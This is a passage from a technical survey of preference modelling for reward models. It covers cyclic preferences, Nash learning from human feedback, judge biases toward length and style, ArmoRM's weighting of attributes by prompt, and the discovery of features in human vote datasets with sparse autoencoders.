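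However, a vector has no "highest" value, so it gives no simple ranking of responses. It can also fail to represent a response that is better than all the others. Suppose A, B and C are wrong answers that form a cycle because of their style, and D is correct, so it should beat all three. On a single circle, D can beat only responses in the half-circle ahead of it, but A, B and C are spread around the whole circle. Huang and colleagues prove that longer vectors can solve this for some cycles, but that no fixed length is enough for every cycle.

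Their solution is to add an ordinary score to the vector term:

$$s_{ij} = r_i - r_j + (\text{vector term}).$$

The vector term has a maximum size, so D beats all the others if its score is high enough, even when the others form a cycle. In theory, the score contains the ranking and the vectors contain only the cycles, but this requires the vectors to average zero. In one trained model, they averaged about (0.13, −0.51), so the vector term may also contain part of the ranking, and the score can't be read as a clean measure of overall quality.

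### Results on ordinary preference data

Zhang and colleagues report that, with a small base model, their best vector model scored 82.3% on RewardBench and Bradley–Terry scored 74.9%. With a larger base model, the scores were 91.9% and 90.6%. Huang and colleagues later compared the methods on RewardBench 2 using the same larger base model. Bradley–Terry scored 70.10%, the better of two vector models 70.08%, and the better of two hybrids 70.95%. Neither benchmark is designed to contain cycles, so even the larger gains may not come from representing them. They may come instead from a more flexible output being easier to train.

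Zhang and colleagues also used both kinds of preference model to train Llama 3 8B. After three rounds with their own algorithm, the AlpacaEval results against GPT-4 Turbo were:

| Preference model | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, 2B | 44.2% | 42.2% | 2,151 |
| Vector, 2B | 48.3% | 37.7% | 2,582 |
| Bradley–Terry, 8B | 38.6% | 40.4% | 1,969 |
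| Vector, 8B | 41.5% | 39.0% | 3,249 |

The vector models led to higher raw win rates but longer responses, and their advantage disappeared once the benchmark controlled for length. Zhang and colleagues suggest that vectors may be better at recognising the value of comprehensive answers. They may also be better at detecting a judge's preference for length. When the researchers normalised for length during one round of training with the 2B models, the length-controlled win rates were nearly the same, at 45.55% for the vector model and 45.51% for Bradley–Terry.

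The best training results of Huang and colleagues make it even less clear that cycles are responsible. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, their full method reached a win rate of 46.8% with a small preference model, compared with 40.9% for Bradley–Terry. But much of the training signal comes from the ordinary score, because the method phases in the vector term gradually. In round $t$, it multiplies the score difference by $1 + 1/\sqrt{t}$ and the vector term by $1 - 1/\sqrt{t}$. The vector term therefore has no effect in the first round, and by the third its multiplier is only 0.42, compared with 1.58 for the score difference.

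### Preferences as a game

Even a perfect model of cyclic preferences doesn't tell a developer which response to train for. Nash learning from human feedback, which Google DeepMind introduced, treats the choice as a game between two language models. Each tries to write responses that beat the other's:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

At the solution, a Nash equilibrium, neither model can do better by changing its responses. Because the game is symmetric, the equilibrium model wins at least half of its comparisons against any opponent. Here is how this works for a cycle with unequal majorities:

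| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average | Share at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 80% | 40% | 60% | 20% |
| B | 20% | – | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| C | 60% | 40% | – | 50% | 60% |

Bradley–Terry scores A highest because it ranks responses by their average win rate when each pair is compared equally often. A model trained hard on that score would nearly always write A, although people prefer C to A 60% of the time. The equilibrium model writes C most often because C beats the otherwise strong A. It also writes A and B some of the time, so nothing beats the mixture, which wins exactly half of its comparisons against each of the three responses.

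The two approaches can also differ when there is no cycle. In the earlier example with groups of 60% and 40%, Bradley–Terry ranked B first even though A beat each rival. The Nash solution is to write A every time.

Liu and colleagues prove that, without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the equilibrium mixes responses if and only if no response beats all the others by majority. If there are no ties, the mixture includes at least three responses. They present mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences. With random rankings by three labelers, the chance that one of $n$ responses beats all the others shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so mixtures become the norm as $n$ grows.

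However, the protection for minorities depends on the majority having no clear favourite. If 51% of people prefer A to everything else, the equilibrium model always writes A, however strongly the other 49% object. When the model mixes responses, it chooses one at random for each user, so someone who wants C may get B, and asking again may produce a different answer. A developer who knew which response each user preferred could serve all of them better by personalising.

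In practice, developers usually train one model against its own earlier responses. Zhang and colleagues prove that their version of this method approaches equilibrium, but the proof covers the average of all the models produced during training, while their experiments test the models from individual rounds. This difference can matter when preferences are cyclic. A model that mostly writes A learns to write more C, which then makes B more attractive, and so on, so the model from any one round may be far from equilibrium even if the average is close to it.

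## Breaking a holistic preference into attributes

A judge who adds up weighted marks, one who counts the attributes on which each response is better and one who applies a veto can all cast the same vote. To tell them apart, researchers need information about the attributes. In decomposition by design, they name the attributes in advance, and people or models rate responses on each one. Hosking and colleagues' list of ten error types is an example. In decomposition by discovery, researchers start from existing votes and search the responses for features that predict the winner.

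### Answers with deliberate flaws

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) tested how different kinds of flaw affect a single verdict. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in twelve ways. Some answers were correct, and others contained minor factual errors (such as invented names or wrong numbers), major ones (such as bad advice), spelling mistakes or grammatical mistakes. Each type came in two lengths, about 100 words and about 50. The researchers checked every answer by hand and edited those that didn't fit.

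Crowd workers and two language models, GPT-4 and Claude-1, judged 5,280 comparisons between these answers. Twenty experts, all with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged 200 of them. The table gives Elo scores for five types of answer.

| | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1,091 | 1,162 | 1,482 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1,029 | 1,096 |
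| Several minor factual errors, 100 words | 1,032 | 1,024 | 1,206 |
| Several major factual errors, 100 words | 1,025 | 892 | 861 |
| Grammatical mistakes, 100 words | 1,015 | 1,108 | 771 |

Crowd workers and GPT-4 rated answers with several minor errors above short answers that were entirely correct. GPT-4 also rated answers with major factual errors above those with grammatical mistakes. The experts didn't share this bias, though Wu and Aji present it as general. The experts rated short correct answers and answers with minor errors about equally, and put answers with major errors 216 points below those with grammatical mistakes. Their scores are imprecise, since each type of answer appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons, but the 216-point gap is probably not due to chance.

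Crowd workers and GPT-4 seem to have gone wrong for different reasons. One answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day against stress, along with "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. Judging by their scores, crowd workers would prefer a correct answer to one with errors like these only about 59% of the time, which suggests that many of them didn't read closely or check anything. GPT-4 sometimes pointed out major errors in its written justifications and still preferred the flawed answer to a short correct one, so it gave detail a heavy weight in at least some of its verdicts.

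### Separate scores for accuracy, helpfulness and language

Wu and Aji then asked judges to compare each pair separately on accuracy, helpfulness and language, and calculated an Elo score for each quality. They queried GPT-4 once per quality.

| GPT-4's scores | Single verdict | Accuracy | Helpfulness | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1,482 | 1,200 | 1,384 | 1,415 |
| Correct, 50 words | 1,096 | 1,158 | 1,009 | 1,199 |
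| Several minor factual errors | 1,206 | 993 | 1,248 | 1,200 |
| Several major factual errors | 861 | 794 | 926 | 995 |
| Grammatical mistakes | 771 | 1,018 | 908 | 560 |

When GPT-4 judged accuracy alone, it rated short correct answers 165 points above those with several minor errors, the reverse of its overall judgment. Crowd workers did not improve significantly. They scored short answers 963 for accuracy when the answers were correct and 955 when they contained several major errors. Asking about accuracy separately doesn't help people who haven't checked the facts.

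GPT-4's separate scores also influenced each other. It scored correct answers 420 points higher on language than answers with major factual errors, though neither contained deliberate language mistakes. It also scored ungrammatical answers 182 points lower on accuracy than correct ones, though neither contained factual errors. Some of this may be fair, because "language" included clarity and coherence, and bad grammar can obscure a claim. But it looks a lot like a halo effect, which asking separate questions didn't prevent. A developer who gave language no weight would still penalise bad grammar through the accuracy score.

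Even with three separate scores, it's still unclear which answer is better overall. Their plain average is 1,122 for short correct answers and 1,147 for answers with several minor errors, so weighting them equally still ranks the answers with errors higher, the problem that separate scores were meant to correct. The short answers rank higher only if accuracy counts about 1.45 times as much as helpfulness. Wu and Aji advise against combining the scores because it's unclear which quality should have priority. Separate scores are enough to describe a model's strengths and weaknesses, but reinforcement learning needs a single reward.

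### ArmoRM

*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) describes ArmoRM, a reward model that scores 19 attributes and then combines them. Wang, Xiong and colleagues, who wrote the paper, object to the common practice of reducing detailed ratings to votes.

ArmoRM builds on a Llama 3 reward model with 8 billion parameters, already trained on votes. The researchers left that model's internal representation of a response unchanged and fitted a linear regression on top of it to predict the ratings in eight datasets, including ratings for helpfulness, correctness, honesty, safety, verbosity and code readability. People gave some of these ratings and GPT-4 gave others, under different instructions, so the researchers kept similar attributes separate. For example, ArmoRM has one helpfulness score based on human ratings and another based on GPT-4's.

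Most of the scores rose with verbosity. To remove this, the researchers subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each attribute's score $r_i$:

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}.$$

Each $\lambda_i$ is the same for every prompt and was chosen so that the corrected score had zero rank correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback. Like the other corrections for length, this one can remove credit for useful detail.

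A small network, called a gating network, then reads the prompt and assigns a weight $g_i(x)$ to each attribute. The weights can't be negative and add up to 1. The final reward is

$$R(x,y) = \sum_i g_i(x)\, r_i'(x,y).$$

An invented example with two attributes shows why the weights should depend on the prompt.

| | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward if safety has weight 0.8 | Reward if safety has weight 0.1 |
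|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed response | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.83 |
| Cautious response | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.54 |

If the user asks how to make a dangerous chemical, the cautious response should win. For a maths problem, safety hardly matters, so a low weight makes sense. A reward model with fixed weights would have to give safety the same weight for both prompts.

People chose ArmoRM's attributes, but its gating network learned the weights from ten datasets of preference pairs, using the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. ArmoRM makes the weights implicit in the votes visible but doesn't correct them, so if voters dislike refusals even when a request is dangerous, the network can learn to give safety a low weight on such prompts.

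ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley–Terry model it was built on, and came close to the score of a 340-billion-parameter model. It improved most on difficult chat prompts and reasoning, and did slightly worse on ordinary chat. Since ArmoRM was also trained on additional ratings and votes, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from separating the attributes. Its verbosity correction didn't cover other style preferences, such as the preference for bold text that Zhang and colleagues found.

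Named scores also give little information about how the model computes them. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the internals of reward models, measures the depth in the network at which half of the final score difference between two responses has appeared. In a Skywork model with a single score, this point was about 90% of the way through. In ArmoRM it came earlier and varied much more between pairs, which *reward-lens* attributes to the multi-attribute design. That may be right, but the two models were also trained differently and could differ for other reasons.

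### Finding features in existing votes

A list drawn up in advance can only contain what somebody thought of. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) let an algorithm propose the features instead. They applied the same procedure separately to each of seven preference datasets:

1. Convert each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one response's embedding from the other's.
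2. Train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This is a small network that has to reconstruct its input from a few active features. Here it learns 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair.
3. Show a language model five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and have it describe how the responses differ, for example "uses emojis". Another model applies the description to 300 new pairs, and the researchers keep it only if the results correlate significantly with the feature.
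4. Estimate how each feature relates to the votes, holding the difference in length constant.

The last step is a logistic regression,

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell),$$

where $z_j$ shows how much more of feature $j$ the first response has, $\ell$ is the difference in word count, and $\beta_j$ is the feature's implicit weight. To make the weights easier to read, the researchers convert them into changes in win rate.

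The first three steps don't use the votes, so a developer can run them before paying annotators. They show how the responses differ, and therefore which preferences a dataset could measure. PRISM and Community Alignment gave their annotators the same instruction, to start conversations about values, but the responses vary in different ways. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and vary in tone and in whether they engage with the question. Community Alignment asked one model for four responses with diverse values, and those vary more in content, such as whether they bring up social justice.

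### How much a few features explain

To see how much of people's preferences the features capture, Movva and colleagues compared them with a reward model trained on the same votes. They measured both by AUC, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The last column gives the features' gain over guessing as a fraction of the reward model's gain.

| | Reward model | Features | Share of the gain |
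|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.716 | 0.700 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.671 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.687 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.717 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.587 | 30% |

The average share is 67% across the five datasets in the table, although the researchers' summary refers to seven. The features also achieved 84% of the gain from using the full embeddings, so compressing 1,536 numbers into a handful of active features lost fairly little of that gain.

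These shares are relative to what the reward model can predict, and it predicts Arena votes only moderately well. The researchers also removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding questions, partly because embeddings are unlikely to show whether a response is correct. The features therefore describe taste much better than they describe how people react to errors, and accuracy hardly appears among them.

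### Opposite tastes in different datasets

Across the datasets, people consistently preferred structured formatting and direct answers that stay on topic. Most other preferences were specific to one dataset, and some reversed between datasets. Reddit users favoured informal language (+7 percentage points in win rate) and jokes in place of advice (+3), while annotators for HH-RLHF and PRISM marked both down. Reddit users also liked responses that took a critical stance, which annotators for Community Alignment disliked.

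Reddit users voted on other people's comments in public threads, while the annotators judged chatbots, so the same person might well choose differently in the two settings. Whatever the cause, the conflict matters for training because developers often mix several datasets. Opposite preferences could then cancel out, or those in the larger dataset could dominate.

The largest effect on Chatbot Arena was voters' dislike of refusals, which lowered a response's win rate by 31 points. In the pairs where this feature was most active, one response typically refused a toxic request and the other complied, and voters overwhelmingly chose the one that complied. Voters also preferred responses with sexual content, and this preference remained when the researchers removed every pair that included a refusal.

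### Relabelling votes against refusals

Movva and colleagues then reversed the votes in up to 1,000 of the Arena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, so that the refusal became the preferred response. A small Llama reward model trained on the original votes had an accuracy of 8.9% on the safety questions in RewardBench 2. When trained on the changed votes, its accuracy was 46.2%, and its results on other questions stayed about the same.

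Guessing would score 25%, so the original votes had taught the reward model to prefer unsafe responses. With the relabelled votes, it was still wrong more than half the time. The experiment tested only the reward model, so it doesn't show how a language model trained with it would behave. Still, it demonstrates an advantage of decomposition, because the researchers could find the votes responsible for a problem and change only those.

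The same relabelling changed Arena's rankings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 Elo points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. The new ranking may well be more useful to a safety-minded developer, but it no longer reflects what voters preferred, because 1,000 of their votes now count towards the responses they rejected.

### Separate weights for each annotator

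Community Alignment records who cast each vote, so Movva and colleagues could also estimate how a feature's weight varies between people. They assumed that annotator $a$'s weight comes from a normal distribution around the average:

$$\beta_{j,a} \sim N(\beta_j,\, \tau_j^2).$$

A large $\tau_j$ means that people differ greatly in how they weight attribute $j$. The largest value was 0.42, for a preference for paragraphs over lists, and the next largest was 0.22. The average weight for paragraphs was −0.37, so most annotators preferred lists, but the researchers estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs.

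To work with few votes per person, the researchers started each person's weight at the average and moved it only as far as that person's votes justified. After 16 conversations, adjusting the weight for paragraphs raised AUC by up to 1.1%, a small gain but from a single feature. The method also lets a developer choose which features to personalise, so somebody who likes paragraphs can get them without also getting answers that match their politics.

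### Principles written in plain language

*Inverse Constitutional AI*, by Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), also starts from votes but describes them with written principles. A language model suggests rules that might explain the choice in individual pairs, such as "select the more polite output". The method groups similar rules, keeps one from each group, tests how well each remaining rule predicts the votes, and retains the best. A language model can then use this short list, or constitution, to judge new pairs.

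The rules are easy to read and edit, and a useful list can come from as few as 65 votes. But the list contains no numerical weights, so when one rule favours a concise answer and another a detailed one, which matters more depends on the language model that applies them. Findeis and colleagues point out that quite different lists may explain the same votes equally well.

Movva and colleagues compared the top ten features from their autoencoder method with the top ten from Inverse Constitutional AI on each of five datasets. Of the 50 features from their method, 43 significantly predicted votes, compared with 28 from Inverse Constitutional AI. On Arena, the rules written by Inverse Constitutional AI missed the preference for unsafe responses. They tended to be broad, such as a preference for creative and clear answers, while the autoencoder found narrower patterns.

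Researchers can also look for features inside a reward model. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) does this and uses GPT-4o to describe the features, including one for structured, analytical content and another for ethical considerations.

### What a discovered weight can hide

In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 points. Annotators probably disliked these mentions because they were irrelevant. A user who asked for ideas for a formal outfit got advice about renting clothes to reduce waste, and a beginner who wanted to build a website was told to consider its environmental impact. Indifference to the environment is a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these votes could still learn to penalise mentions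 of sustainability even when a user asks about it.

The regression can't separate the two explanations, because it holds only length constant. If responses about sustainability also tend to be off-topic, the weight for sustainability includes the penalty for being off-topic. Movva and colleagues say that their features may not cause people's choices, and that a model can learn a feature whether or not it's causal.

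The descriptions are approximate too. With 300 test pairs and a correction for testing 32 features, a description can pass with a correlation of only about 0.18. About 20 of the 32 features in a typical dataset passed, and the average correlation was 0.33. A label such as "emphasizes sustainability" is therefore more a reason to read the underlying responses, as the researchers recommend, than a finding in itself. Annotators' explanations offer some support for the descriptions, since 60.4% mentioned at least one active feature, compared with 33.3% for random inactive features.

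### The case for letting annotators decide

Both kinds of decomposition produce several numbers that somebody has to combine. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) argue in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* that the annotator should combine them.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky are mainly concerned with how to infer a preference between two text-generating systems from judgments of individual texts. The usual method averages ratings, which assumes that people want the highest average quality. Some may instead prefer whichever system wins more than half of its comparisons. Others may compare the worst texts from each, because one offensive message can make a system unusable however good the rest are. Since no rule suits all of these people, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky propose showing each annotator several texts from both systems and asking how likely it is that one system is better.

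They make the same argument about attributes. An unweighted average of marks for coherence, factual accuracy and grammar gives all three equal weight and treats them as independent, although one may be a consequence of another. For instance, a contradiction can make a text both incoherent and partly false, so the average counts one fault twice. Annotators who rate attributes should therefore also say directly which text they prefer.

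An annotator giving an overall verdict can consider how much an error matters in context. A wrong date may hardly matter in a film recommendation but ruin a visa application, and a fixed weight on accuracy can't reflect that difference. An overall verdict can also follow any rule, including Clara's veto, which no weighted sum of her marks reproduces, and it can reflect qualities that nobody put on the list.

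Numerical ratings can reverse a preference before anyone chooses weights. Suppose an annotator's true opinion runs from 0 to 5, but the form accepts only whole numbers and the annotator rounds up. System X always writes texts worth 3.0, which get a 3. Half of system Y's texts are worth 2.1 and get a 3, and the other half are worth 3.1 and get a 4. X is better on average (3.0 to 2.6), but Y has the higher average rating (3.5 to 3). Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that this can happen whenever rounding favours the worse system by more than the true difference between the two.

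They also tested their approach with 90 crowd workers, who read stories by people and by four sizes of GPT-3. The researchers expected five results: each larger model should beat the next smaller one, people should beat the smallest model, and people and the largest model should tie. Asking directly about the systems produced all five results, while averaging ratings produced two. This is encouraging, but one of the five was a tie, which an imprecise method would also find. The experiment also tested how to combine judgments of several stories, not whether annotators combine attributes better than a formula does.

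### The case for weights that people can inspect

Annotators who give an overall verdict use weights too, but the developer can't see them. Wang and colleagues imagine a reward that comes 40% from helpfulness and 60% from length. If the model scores the two parts separately, a developer can spot the problem and base the reward on helpfulness alone. OpenAI had no such breakdown of its thumbs-up data before the GPT-4o update.

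Leaving the judgment to annotators also assumes that they have noticed what matters. The crowd workers who gave nearly the same accuracy score to correct answers and badly wrong ones could not have combined accuracy sensibly with other attributes. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky want to represent people's preferences faithfully, including uninformed ones. That standard is right for finding out what people like, but too low for a model that people will rely on for facts. For such a model, a separate score from someone who has checked the facts is worth having even if annotators would have ignored it.

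Their proposal also still needs a formula. Each annotator combines the evidence in their own way, but the researchers then average the annotators' stated probabilities. A person who says 95% therefore moves the result much further than one who says 55%, and somebody still has to decide whether that is fair.

Visible weights can also mislead. ArmoRM has two helpfulness scores. If they rise and fall together, the gating network could put all the weight on either one with almost the same result, so a low weight on one wouldn't mean that it was unimportant.

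The two positions are partly compatible, since Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend collecting attribute ratings as well as an overall preference. A developer who has both can fit a model that predicts the overall votes from the attribute ratings, then examine the votes it gets wrong. If people keep rejecting responses that score well on every attribute, the list may be missing an attribute or the annotators may be applying a veto. Different people should supply the two kinds of judgment, because Hosking and colleagues found that rating attributes first changes the overall verdict.
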